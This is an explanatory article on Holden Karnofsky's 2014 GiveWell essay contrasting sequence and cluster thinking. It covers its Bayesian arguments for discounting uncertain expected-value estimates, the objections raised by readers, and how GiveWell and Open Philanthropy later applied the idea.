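# Holden Karnofsky's "Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking" (2014) and its influence

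## The 2014 essay and the two ways of deciding it describes

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a long essay Holden Karnofsky wrote for the GiveWell blog in June 2014, contrasts two ways of making decisions when both the facts and the values at stake are very uncertain. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the world, takes a best guess on each key question and accepts whatever the guesses imply. In cluster thinking, a person considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs the conclusions, limiting how much the uncertain ones can count. Karnofsky wanted people to explore with sequence thinking and make the final choice with cluster thinking. He did not claim the ideas were original and listed several precedents, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock's contrast between "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big one.

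### Why GiveWell needed a way to decide

Karnofsky is a co-founder of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors. GiveWell became a full-time project in 2007, when he and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs and raised $300,000 from former coworkers. In its early years the staff chose their fields in advance and turned away charities outside them. In September 2011, GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, which would take about 25% of its research time and consider any giving opportunity in any sector. Donors had already committed at least $1 million to whatever the staff picked. Far more money might come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who were launching a foundation called Good Ventures and had come to GiveWell for advice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the Labs grew out of that meeting. GiveWell Labs took the name Open Philanthropy Project in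 2014 and has been Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

A grantmaker open to any cause has to compare very different options, such as bednets in sub-Saharan Africa, research on risky responses to climate change, and work to stop the abuse of animals on factory farms. The textbook method is to calculate each option's expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, and then fund the option with the highest total. GiveWell wanted to do as much good as possible with each dollar, but its staff rated options on several criteria, on something close to a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and favoured those that did well on many of them. A charity could not win under this system on one very high number alone, and some readers found this odd in an organisation that set out to maximize the good it did.

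Part of the explanation is in GiveWell's April 2013 post *Deep value judgments and worldview characteristics*, in which Karnofsky laid out the beliefs of the people with the final say over research. They gave every human life equal intrinsic value, regardless of nationality. They mainly wanted to reduce suffering and tragic death and to give people more control over their lives. They judged actions by their consequences and aimed to do the most good in expectation, even when that made them less certain of doing any good.

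Karnofsky didn't think anyone could practically reach confident views on questions such as how much an animal's suffering counts next to a person's, or whether it is better to save a five-year-old or a fifteen-year-old. He thought the same about whether it is good to create a new life, and whether a donor should value future people who would otherwise never exist in the same way as lives saved. He wasn't convinced that GiveWell needed confident views on these questions, since further thought seemed unlikely to change its recommendations much.

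Besides these values, Karnofsky described two broad beliefs about how the world works. GiveWell's staff doubted impressive claims by default, even when they could see no specific flaw, because in their experience most claims weakened under scrutiny and the most impressive weakened the most. They also expected economic development and human empowerment to do good in many ways that nobody could foresee, including for the far future. That made them reluctant to name any one cause as the best. The next dollar could do more good on a smaller problem with more room for funding than on the most important problem in the world.

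Readers pressed Karnofsky on animals, and one asked how many he would condemn to a factory farm to save one person from malaria. He replied that he had deliberately not answered, because he could imagine himself saying "less than 1", "More than a billion", or anything in between a year later. He added that GiveWell avoided major debates on questions that were not "highly action-relevant". That defence was reasonable while every top charity served poor people, but it became harder to maintain once GiveWell Labs was looking at farm animals and global catastrophes, because a formula that multiplies by a number that uncertain can favour almost any charity. Karnofsky needed a way to choose without first settling the number, and his 2014 essay defends one.

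### One model or many perspectives

The two styles differ most in how they handle robustness. Karnofsky defined a robust conclusion as one likely to hold up given more information, more perspectives or a better model, though he admitted that this definition was loose. Robustness differs from precision, since an exact figure can rest on shaky reasoning. A cluster thinker "sandboxes" a perspective that lacks robustness, limiting its weight however large the stakes it implies. A very uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than it would if the figure were 10.

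This rests on a distinction between ordinary chance and model uncertainty, the possibility that a model has the wrong structure or leaves out something important. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a donor might also give a charity a 50% chance of failing for some reason nobody has thought of. By default, a sequence thinker uses both figures in the calculation in the same way, while a cluster thinker trusts a conclusion less when it depends on figures like the one for the charity.

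Cluster thinkers also rely on the outside view, which is based on expert opinion, track records and similar past cases. The inside view, by contrast, is based on a causal account of the case itself. Karnofsky gave a baseball example in the comments. Without any theory of how the game will go, someone might back a team because it wins more than half its games, its opponent loses more than half, its starting pitcher has a winning record and it is playing at home. Many cluster thinkers also apply what he called regression to normality, the principle that an argument needs more robust support the stranger its practical implications are.

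His main example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, with a charity doing basic research to improve the odds that humans eventually colonize space. For the vaccination charity, the sequence thinker divides the reduction in a child's risk of death by the cost per child to get lives saved per dollar. For the space charity, they multiply the improvement in the odds of colonization by the value of colonization, expressed as a number of lives, and divide by the charity's annual spending. They then apply a series of discounts, each to the result of the previous one.

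| Reason for the discount | Rotavirus vaccination | Space colonization research |
|---|---|---|
| Costs may be understated and evidence overstated | 50% | – |
| The calculation is speculative | – | 95% |
| Doubts about the organisation's competence | 50% | 75% |
| Experts look more favourably on the vaccination charity | – | 80% |
| Charities like the vaccination charity have a better track record | – | 95% |
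| Share of the original estimate that remains | 25% | 0.0125% |

The last row, which is simple multiplication, means that the space charity wins if its unadjusted estimate is more than 2,000 times the other charity's. The estimate can easily be that large when it counts all the people who might ever live on other planets. In Karnofsky's example, the space charity comes out ahead and the sequence thinker funds it.

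Some invented figures show how fragile that is. Suppose vaccination saves a life for $1,000 before the discounts and $4,000 after them. Suppose also that the space charity spends $1 million a year and improves the odds of colonization by one in a billion, and that colonization is worth 10 million billion lives. After all the discounts, the space charity saves a life for $800. If colonization is worth a tenth as much, the price rises to $8,000 and vaccination wins. The value of colonization is uncertain by far more than a factor of ten.

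A cluster thinker takes in the same facts and the same calculations. The estimate for vaccination is strikingly good and probably not badly wrong, so it counts heavily. The estimate for space is even better, but it counts only slightly in that charity's favour because it is so uncertain. The quality of the organisation, the experts and the track record all favour vaccination, and the cluster thinker is fairly confident in those signals, so they choose the vaccination charity. Both thinkers do the expected-value calculation, but the sequence thinker uses expert opinion and track record to shrink one large estimate, while the cluster thinker counts each as a separate consideration.

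Karnofsky clarified that the two styles agree when an expected-value estimate is robust enough, because no outside view is certain enough to outweigh it. He added that a cluster thinker does not replace speculative probabilities with tiny ones. In the example, the cluster thinker decides which charity to fund without ever forming a view on how likely or how valuable space colonization is. Karnofsky regarded both styles as approximations to an ideal way of reasoning, which he tried to formalize in a separate supplement.

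### The case for choosing by cluster thinking

The simplest argument is that one mistake can undermine a long chain of guesses. Karnofsky's example was the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that someone will revive them. Hanson listed ten conditions that all have to hold. He gave nine of them a probability of 80% and one a probability of 50%, which multiply to about 6.7%. In a 2009 passage that *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis* quotes, Hanson also valued a 5% chance of revival at $125,000 for someone earning $50,000 a year. That was about the top price for the service at the time, so the chain supports signing up. But if one of the 80% figures should have been one in 100,000, the chance of revival falls below one in a million and, by Hanson's method, is worth about two dollars.

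Karnofsky added that such errors mostly push in one direction, because people overrate their plans and forget conditions the plans depend on. Fixing the errors would therefore usually move their conclusions back towards what is normal. This is plausible, but he mostly asserted it. A model can also leave out a benefit, and Karnofsky expected most of the impact of donations to come from effects that nobody had listed.

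He next argued that good forecasters already work this way. The election forecaster Nate Silver gets worried when his forecasts differ radically from those of his competitors, and combined forecasts tend to beat individual ones. If one component of a prediction system disagrees with the rest by a factor of ten billion, a sensible engineer looks for a bug in the code. Donors can copy this caution, but the analogy is weaker for them because forecasters learn how far to trust each model by checking it against results, and donors have much less to check against. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the comments that donors may have data on the parts of a causal model but often none on the whole, because they want to predict something that nobody has ever been able to measure.

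In another argument, Karnofsky asked the reader to imagine being drunk and following a chain of reasoning that gives a high expected value to jumping from a height. The drunk person could discount that value to account for being drunk, but would have to guess by how much with the same impaired brain. A fixed limit on what an uncertain argument can justify works better, because it applies whatever the argument is. Sober people are less impaired, but Karnofsky argued that they easily overestimate how much less, particularly when they judge themselves by their arguments rather than by their success in achieving their goals.

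The same limit makes it harder to justify obvious, immediate harm by pointing to huge, speculative benefits later, which he thought was the reasoning behind some violent political fanaticism. He did not rule out such trade-offs, but he thought that worse means require a more robust case for the ends, and that a bigger claimed benefit can't substitute for that robustness. He also acknowledged a drawback, which is that a person who gives weight to what is normal will go along with whatever terrible things are normal at the time.

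Listing an action's possible outcomes and multiplying their values by their probabilities doesn't help much when the main effects are ones nobody has thought of. Karnofsky believed that expert opinion and common-sense morality are useful in these cases because they often support the same conclusions as arguments one hasn't heard yet. For example, an amateur stock trader with a brilliant theory should still assume it is worth nothing.

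His last argument, which he expected to persuade the fewest people, was about learning. Sequence thinkers tend to settle on a best guess and act on it. When they investigate, they focus on the few numbers that dominate the model, such as the value of space colonization, and those are often the hardest to learn about. To a cluster thinker, most hard choices look close, so resolving any of a dozen smaller uncertainties might change the answer. His only evidence for this was his impression that much of the effective altruism community, people who try to work out how to do the most good, dismissed whole areas too quickly.

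### What sequence thinking is for

Karnofsky nevertheless thought the world needed more sequence thinking, and needed it more than it needed cluster thinking. Effective altruists might defer too little to what is normal, but in his view most people defer far too much. By ignoring convention for a while, people can follow a chain of reasoning to ideas they would otherwise have rejected. As evidence, he cited his own initial resistance to the claims that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, that letting workers move between countries could bring large gains, and that certain global catastrophic risks deserve special worry. Each had seemed to him like naive logic, but he came to regard all of them as extremely important once he saw how much work lay behind them.

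Sequence thinking is also much easier to challenge, because each assumption is explicit. A hunch that a certain kind of plan turns out badly, by contrast, may come from years of experience that a person can't put into words. Karnofsky thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had done more good by forcing the staff to examine their views than by ranking charities.

Sequence thinking also has the advantage of leading to deeper understanding. People who rely on it ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject and at first hold worse views on it than cluster thinkers do, but they improve more with study, until they can make predictions in situations where past patterns no longer apply. Because sequence thinking puts everything into one framework, it also counters scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a small benefit as about one a thousand times larger. Karnofsky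 was less sure that it protects against bias in general, because when most of the inputs are guesses, a person can often reach whatever conclusion they wanted.

GiveWell's staff would therefore trace how a charity's work was supposed to help and estimate its cost per life saved, but give that estimate limited weight in the final recommendation. When a cluster thinker finds no flaw in an argument and still gives it little weight, the person making it should make the conclusion more robust instead of continuing to defend the logic. Karnofsky took the case for giving to poor countries more seriously after learning that people he respected mostly agreed with it, that sceptical estimates of the cost per life saved were still impressive, and that aid agencies had helped eradicate smallpox, though none of these facts answered a specific objection.

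He allowed one large exception, for ideas that contradict conventional wisdom but have a compelling logic of their own. He thought that most of these ideas are wrong as they stand but that many contain something valuable. His rule of thumb was to bet on such an idea if doing so helps people test, refine and spread it, and doesn't crowd out a more promising bet on another new idea. By this rule, it can make sense to found an organisation on a theory that its founders think is probably mistaken. His example was GiveWell, whose estimates in 2006 and 2007 were far too optimistic. Donors who followed its recommendations then did good largely by helping it grow and improve. The rule also explains how someone can promote the philosopher Peter Singer's argument for giving much more to the poor while giving less than it implies they should. A critic could object that this conveniently excuses people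 from giving more. Karnofsky also concluded that an organisation that moves a lot of money should back several causes at once.

### Two objections from readers

When a cluster thinker can't list all the perspectives behind a decision, other people can't easily tell whether those perspectives exist. Karnofsky had suggested that an intelligent person who gives one weak reason for a belief may be drawing on many reasons and naming only one. Helen Toner, who later became an AI policy researcher, replied in the comments that this looks very much like rationalization, where a person who loses one argument produces another. Karnofsky conceded that the two are hard to tell apart and that he often mistook each for the other. When unsure, he gave the person's view intermediate weight, and he wished sequence thinkers would be slower to dismiss people who were credible on other grounds.

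Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee who liked much of the essay, worried at least as much about fooling himself. Someone with ten arguments for a view can dismiss the loss of any one, because nine remain and few critics have the patience to refute several at once. He proposed that cluster thinkers should re-examine their other arguments whenever one is badly weakened. Karnofsky agreed about the danger. He said people can rationalize with sequence thinking too, though its openness may protect those who seek criticism. He thus conceded most of the objection. In cluster thinking, one person usually assigns the weights privately, and Beckstead's remedy only works if that person is honest enough to apply it.

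The essay contrasts GiveWell's approach with that of the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which leading economists rank solutions to global problems. Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, thought this unfair because the panel uses cost-benefit ratios as one input and often departs from the ranking they imply, which looked to him like cluster thinking. Karnofsky replied that pure examples of sequence thinking hardly exist and that the Copenhagen Consensus was about as close as any. He said the published analysis centred on the ratios and that the panel did not seem to disclose its reasons for departing from them.

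The 2012 exercise mostly supports Todd. Researchers for Copenhagen Consensus estimated that each dollar spent on family planning would bring benefits worth $90 to $150, but the panel ranked it 18th. The panel ranked reducing undernutrition in young children first, with estimated benefits of $30 per dollar. A project to reinvent the toilet had estimated benefits of $40 per dollar but came 24th, partly because the panel judged the analysis "highly speculative", which is very close to sandboxing. Five economists each ranked the projects, and the final order was the median of their rankings.

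Karnofsky was at least partly wrong about disclosure, since the economists' individual rankings and commentaries had already appeared in a 2013 book. He had better grounds for saying that the ratios dominated. The panel described costs and benefits as its predominant guide. In its notes on family planning, it called the need important but didn't explain why an option with such a high ratio finished 18th.

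## Whether an uncertain argument's weight should be limited

Karnofsky's mathematical case for discounting shaky estimates goes back to GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples compares a restaurant with three online reviews averaging 5 stars and a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second looks like the safer choice, but ranking by the estimates alone would put the first ahead. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate avoided this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's actual reviews. By that formula, the first restaurant would score about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

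The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what a person expects before seeing the evidence. For charities, Karnofsky assumed that the value of an action follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates one action's value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the action's expected value is X/(X² + 1). That is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Once X exceeds 1, a higher estimate lowers the expected value, because the error grows in step with the estimate. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 1, the expected value would be X/2 and would rise without limit.

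In a second post that year, he showed that independent evidence raises the limit. One estimate of this kind can never bring the expected value above 0.5, but sixteen independent estimates that agree can bring it to 2.

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Steven Kaas (2013) accepted the basic point. He imagined a charity that invents "metawidgets", which are about equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 and have one chance in 10,000 of being worth 100. An analyst who is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, reports that they are worth 100. The report makes a value of 100 about four times as likely but raises the expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54.

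Kaas denied that this reasoning counts against charities working on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. His reply was funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI and so had an interest in the answer. In Karnofsky's bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above average is about 10²² times less likely than an average one, so the model all but rules out extraordinary charities in advance. Kaas quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's point that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich countries. Under a bell curve, such a charity would be almost impossible. Kaas tried a distribution with a fatter tail, in which a charity 100 times as good is only 1,000 times as rare, and argued that ordinary evidence can overcome such odds. For example, people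 who run into a friend abroad soon become sure who it is, even if the odds against that meeting were billions to one.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, the supplement to his essay, answered that he had used the bell curve only as an illustration, and that his prior concerned how good an action looks beforehand to a well-informed person rather than how well it turns out. A naive investor who makes 100 investments can expect a few enormous gains even if all 100 were bad bets. This is a fair answer to critics who point to past triumphs, but it is weaker against the example of vaccination, because donors can now see the evidence before they give.

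### Weighing models by their uncertainty

The supplement begins with two chances to make $100, one that depends on a fair coin and one that depends on an obscure business going public. A cautious investor gives the business a 50% chance too, so the expected winnings are $50 in both cases, but Karnofsky wanted a method that gives the second figure less weight.

In his framework, a person has several models of the world, m₁ to mₙ, and each model mᵢ gives an estimate eᵢ of an action's expected value. Every model has flaws, so the person also considers fᵢ, the estimate that the model would give if somebody smarter and better informed improved it. Nobody knows fᵢ, but the person can describe their beliefs about it with a probability distribution Fᵢ, whose mean is eᵢ. The standard deviation of that distribution, uᵢ, measures how uncertain the model is. If all the distributions are normal and uncorrelated,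 the combined estimate is:

(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + … + eₙ/uₙ²) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + … + 1/uₙ²)

A model with ten times the spread therefore gets a hundredth of the weight. Karnofsky used the investor's poor track record as a second model. Suppose (the figures are not his) that the track record suggests a loss of $20, with a spread of $20. If the coin estimate has a spread of $1, combining it with the track record still gives almost $50, but if the business estimate has a spread of $100, the combined estimate is a loss of about $17.

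Karnofsky applied the discount to the value of the whole action because he distrusted a common way of handling the probabilities inside a model. Some people, for fear of overconfidence, refuse to assign a probability below one in a million to anything they don't understand. If a charity might save 10⁵⁰ lives, its expected value under that rule is at least 10⁴⁴ lives, so a person who doesn't understand the claim ends up certain that the charity is overwhelmingly important. The rule also can't be applied to more than a million incompatible claims, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

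The framework gives an unusual answer to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and promises to save an unimaginably large number of people by magic. However unlikely the story is, some number of people is large enough to make paying look worthwhile. One can avoid this conclusion by giving the story an almost infinitely small probability, or by limiting how much any outcome can be worth. Karnofsky thought such a limit might be appropriate, but it didn't fully explain his reaction. He would happily pay $1 for a well-established 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would still refuse the stranger.

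He got this result by combining two models. The first is a rule of thumb that giving money to strangers in response to such claims is rarely a good idea. The second is the calculation based on the stranger's promise. This calculation is so uncertain that its distribution is almost flat across the range where most of the first model's weight lies. Multiplying the first distribution by a nearly flat one barely changes its shape, so the person sticks with the rule of thumb without having to decide how unlikely the magic is. Karnofsky accepted that the combination still implies some probability that the stranger is telling the truth. He added that this probability needn't be especially low, since other uses of the money might have equally vast effects that nobody knows about.

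### Alice's $1,000

Karnofsky's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014) applies the method to Alice, whose friend Bob wants to build a new operating system for smartphones. Her $1,000 would buy 1% of his company. She looks at the investment in three ways:

- If Bob succeeds, the company could be worth $20 billion. Alice guesses that the chance is one in 10,000, which makes her share worth $20,000, but she thinks the right figure could easily be anywhere from $20 to $20 million.
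- Investors who put in as little work as Alice have earned about 1.3 times their money over three and a half years. Over five years, that turns $1,000 into $1,454.
- Two friends who know about the plan think it is a bad investment, and one of them expects the $1,000 to shrink to $500.

The combined distribution has a median of about $960, slightly less than Alice would put in. When Karnofsky raised the first estimate to $10⁵⁰ and made it far more uncertain, keeping the probability at the $20 mark the same, the median fell to $896. Making the first model more robust instead had a much larger effect. When he gave an 80% chance that the right figure was at least $10,000, the median rose to $6,569.

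Owen Cotton-Barratt objected, in the comments on GiveWell's blog, that the example presented medians as if they were expected values. An expected value is a mean, and a few enormous outcomes can pull a mean far above the median. Karnofsky replied that he and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who designed the distributions, had known about this but failed to mention it. They had made huge outcomes fairly likely so that nobody could say the result depended on ruling them out, and this pushed the means up to implausible levels. Karnofsky added a disclaimer in July 2014 and published the means.

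| Alice's first model | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000, very uncertain | $961 | $5,289 |
| $10⁵⁰, far more uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| More robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Cotton-Barratt then wrote that making the first model wildly more optimistic and uncertain had more than doubled the mean. He seems to have read the wrong figure, because the mean hardly changes in that case and more than doubles only when the model becomes more robust. Karnofsky's main point therefore holds for means as well as medians. But Alice should keep her $1,000 if she goes by the median, and invest it even in the original case if she goes by the mean, because the mean value of her stake is over five times what she pays for it.

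### Where the formula breaks down

Cotton-Barratt also worried about overlapping models. Suppose one model values an action at 10 and another at 100, with equal spreads, so the combined estimate is 55. Adding a slight variation on the first model that also gives 10 lowers the estimate to 40, although the variation adds little information. Karnofsky agreed that his formula exaggerates how much robustness each extra model adds, and suggested tracking how the models' errors vary together. On GiveWell's blog in October 2014, a reader named Colin Rust posted a version of the formula that does this. If the two similar models are almost perfectly correlated, Rust's version brings the estimate back to about 55. Anyone using it still has to guess the correlations, which is hard when the models are rules of thumb.

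Cotton-Barratt also found a problem that affects the answer to Pascal's mugging. In Alice's case, Karnofsky and Steinhardt had combined the models by taking the geometric mean of their probability densities. They chose this over multiplication because multiplying counts the same piece of news three times if all three models use it. But with a geometric mean, a nearly flat distribution still changes the other one. If there are two models, it roughly replaces the other density with its square root, which makes extreme outcomes more likely and can raise the mean by any amount. Steinhardt confirmed this and explained that they had originally multiplied the densities and forgot to change the text when they switched. The answer to the mugging therefore works if the densities are multiplied, but it can fail with the geometric mean.

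Nick Beckstead questioned whether it makes sense to average the models in this way. He imagined one model that values an action at 1,000 with a spread of 10, and another at 10,000 with a spread of 100. The formula gives about 1,089. But under the second model, the value is almost certainly far above 1,000, and Beckstead thought that model should dominate. His first instinct was to multiply each estimate by the probability that its model is right and add the results, which gives 5,500 if the two models are equally likely.

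Karnofsky defended the lower figure, arguing that the first model is far more certain than the second. He said the example seems strange because the two distributions hardly overlap. He agreed that Beckstead's method is correct for rival models of which only one can be true, but thought people more often have several overlapping ways of looking at a question. Cotton-Barratt had already commented, in response to Beckstead, that it is wrong to assume either that exactly one model is correct or that all of them give independent information. He thought that when two confident models disagree radically, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth is unlikely to lie between them.

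Whether sandboxing follows from the mathematics depends on this disagreement. Suppose a well-tested model values a grant at 100, with a spread of 10, and a speculative model values it at a million, with a spread of a million. Karnofsky's formula gives almost exactly 100, and raising the speculative figure and its spread to a trillion barely changes the result. If instead only one of the models can be right, and the speculative one has a 1% chance of being right, the expected value is about 10,100 and grows with the speculative figure. Karnofsky's approach suits several rough measurements of the same thing. Many speculative causes look more like Beckstead's case, because they depend on a claim that is either true or false, such as whether humans can ever settle other planets.

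In 2019, a former GiveWell analyst criticised the project from another direction in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. It starts from a problem that supports Karnofsky's caution, which is that people who choose the best-looking of many uncertain options tend to choose one they have overestimated. The analyst argued, however, that donors rarely have the data to correct for this with Bayes' rule. Karnofsky had said that people should adjust for their priors but could rarely do so with an explicit calculation. The analyst found that odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, and thought that Karnofsky was recommending something closer to ordinary critical thinking. The analyst advised consulting several models without a formula for combining them. Karnofsky had already conceded much of this in 2014, when he called his formal model very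 poorly suited to making actual decisions.

### Whether bigger stakes should count for more

Robert Wiblin, who later hosted the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected to the limit itself. He imagined people who believe that nothing exists beyond the solar system and give a space colonization charity 5 out of 5 for potential impact, but prefer another charity overall. Astronomers then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. Colonization now matters about 10²² times as much, but the charity already has the top score, so their preference doesn't change. Karnofsky replied in the comments on GiveWell's blog that an ideal reasoner could easily react the same way. His formula produces that reaction because the discovery multiplies the spread of the estimate as well as its size. This result is still uncomfortable, because the astronomers' finding is solid and the only doubt is whether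 the charity can bring colonization closer.

Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical result but can lower the average one, because its rare failures come when the most is at stake. Suppose a donor turns down 100 speculative projects in favour of safe ones worth 1 each. If 99 of the speculative projects are worthless and one is worth 1,000, the donor is right 99 times but ends up 900 worse off. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that cases like the drunk person's reasoning were meant to show that sequence thinking leads to clearly irrational choices, not just to choices that usually turn out badly. Alice's example can't settle the disagreement, because it shows how a wild claim affects an estimate, while Wiblin's conjecture is about how often wild claims are true, and neither man had data on that.

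Beckstead made a similar point with smaller stakes. He argued that if refusing to do something would be weird, rude and against company policy, but doing it might cause a nuclear meltdown, that one argument should outweigh the other three even if it is very uncertain. He also worried about rating charities on several criteria and adding up the scores. On a five-point scale, an opera charity might score 1 for the value of its work and 5 each for its staff, transparency and room for more funding, for a total of 16. A vaccination charity that scored 5 for the value of its work and 3 on each of the other criteria would total only 14.

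Karnofsky responded with a refinement the essay had not made clear, that certainty limits how much weight an argument can have but doesn't determine how much it gets. A highly uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and a highly certain one can matter overwhelmingly. This mostly deals with the opera charity example, because good management may be easy to confirm without being very important. The meltdown example is harder, since Karnofsky still held that a sufficiently uncertain argument can't settle a decision by itself. In the supplement, he endorsed a separate rule of thumb, that people should take precautions against the most threatening risks they can think of. That would prevent the meltdown, but then the outcome can depend on which rules of thumb a person uses. He never said how uncertain an argument has to be before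 the limit applies.

Shulman doubted that the limit was as necessary as Karnofsky thought. He thought that when one cause looks billions of times better than another, it is usually because people have worked out the best possible case for only one of them. They might count effects on future generations for that cause but not for the other. If they made the strongest case for both, the gap would shrink, and they could then weigh the remaining evidence in the normal way. Karnofsky agreed that the gap would shrink, but said that guesses about indirect effects, such as what bednets do for the distant future, could still outweigh everything else.

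A calculation by Kaas supports both of them. He supposed that a poor country of 100 million people brings space colonization forward by one month. Saving one life there would then do as much for the far future as reducing the risk of human extinction by one part in billions of billions, so the enormous stakes would count partly in favor of aid too. But at $1,000 per life, aid would match work on preventing extinction only if a $1 million project had no more than about one chance in millions of billions of preventing the disaster. The comparison depends on two guesses, that probability and the one-month figure.

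### Pooling predictions and pooling decisions

In a 2026 online discussion, effective altruists raised a gap in the essay's appeal to successful forecasters. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, notes that pooling several judges' predictions is often more accurate than relying on one. But a cluster thinker combines recommendations about what to do, which can lead to the opposite choice from pooling predictions.

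Suppose that three experts give a project no chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a billion people, and a fourth gives it one chance in 1,000. The average prediction is one in 4,000, or 250,000 lives saved in expectation. A donor who averages the predictions and then maximizes expected value will choose this project over one that is certain to save 1,000 people. A donor who instead asks each expert which project to fund, and goes with the majority, will choose the certain one, thereby sandboxing the fourth expert's view. Forecasting contests can hardly distinguish a probability of one in 4,000 from zero, so they are little help in choosing between these two methods.

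The person defending cluster thinking in that discussion admitted they had assumed the evidence also covered decisions, and planned to look into it. Karnofsky's formula avoids the objection because it combines estimates of value and derives the limit on an argument's weight from their spreads. But a donor who relies on the formula has to defend those spreads, and the success of election forecasters is not evidence that the spreads are right.

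## How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy applied the idea

In December 2023, GiveWell endorsed the essay's argument again while turning down a proposal to rank charities differently. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, by the researcher Adam Salisbury, replies to critics who wanted GiveWell to show how uncertain its figures were. One of these critics, Noah Haber, was a winner of GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work.

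GiveWell estimates how much good a programme does per dollar, as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money to poor households as cash. Haber argued that GiveWell was subject to the optimizer's curse, the tendency to choose options one has overestimated. Haber proposed giving every input a range and running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from those ranges. GiveWell would then base its decisions on a low result, such as the 20th percentile, which 80% of the runs exceed.

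GiveWell's best guess was that a bednet campaign in Uganda was 18 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th percentile of 27. One input, the malaria death rate among children under five, ranged from 0.3% to 0.9%. A donor who funds anything above, say, 10 times cash would fund these nets based on the best guess. Haber's rule uses the 20th percentile instead, which can't be higher than 7, so the donor would turn the nets down unless they also lowered their bar.

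GiveWell agreed to publish more of these ranges but refused to base decisions on them, mainly because its best guesses already include a penalty for weak evidence. For example, a trial of deworming found that treated children earned 10% more as adults, but GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, or a gain of 1.3%. Ranking deworming by the 20th percentile of its range would penalize it a second time for the same weakness. GiveWell could instead put the raw figures into the model and make one correction at the end, but its staff find it easier to judge the plausibility of a 10% rise in income than that of a cost-effectiveness estimate stated as a multiple of cash transfers.

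This answer works only where the staff have made the adjustments, and GiveWell admitted to some lapses. It had cut its estimate of how well nets work by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to allow for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, and it thought the difference was mostly noise. It had also assumed that rotavirus causes 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. It planned to correct such inputs one by one, but conceded that it usually can't tell whether its corrections help because it can't observe the true values.

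All this is close to what the 2014 essay called sequence thinking, since each doubt becomes a discount inside one model. GiveWell turned to cluster thinking because the model may leave out something important, which discounts can't fix. Haber's simulations can't fix it either, since they only vary the inputs already in the model. So GiveWell also asks what experts think of a programme, whether the case for it makes sense in plain words and whether the charity has a good record. It doesn't always convert the answers into multiples of cash. In defending this approach, GiveWell cited its earlier writing, endorsed "cluster-style thinking" and repeated Karnofsky's point that expert opinion often reflects arguments one hasn't heard.

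The essay's influence here is therefore explicit but limited. GiveWell still called its cost-effectiveness estimates its most important perspective and had no settled way of weighing the other perspectives consistently across programmes. In November 2025, GiveWell set its funding bar at 8 times its benchmark, which is still a test of estimated cost-effectiveness.

### Backing several worldviews

Karnofsky closed the 2014 essay with the advice that a large funder can back several causes even if their assumptions contradict each other. He turned this into a policy for Open Philanthropy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, and proposed putting significant resources behind each worldview that Open Philanthropy found highly plausible.

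Karnofsky started with the case against splitting money between causes. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to make companies stop buying eggs from caged hens spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. The campaigns then do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets if a year of hen life counts as much as a year of human life, and 100 times as much if a human year counts for 100 hen years. If hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do no good. The two causes come out about equal only if a human year is worth roughly 10,000 hen years, which would be a strange coincidence. A funder that wants to do the most good in expectation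 therefore seems bound to pick one.

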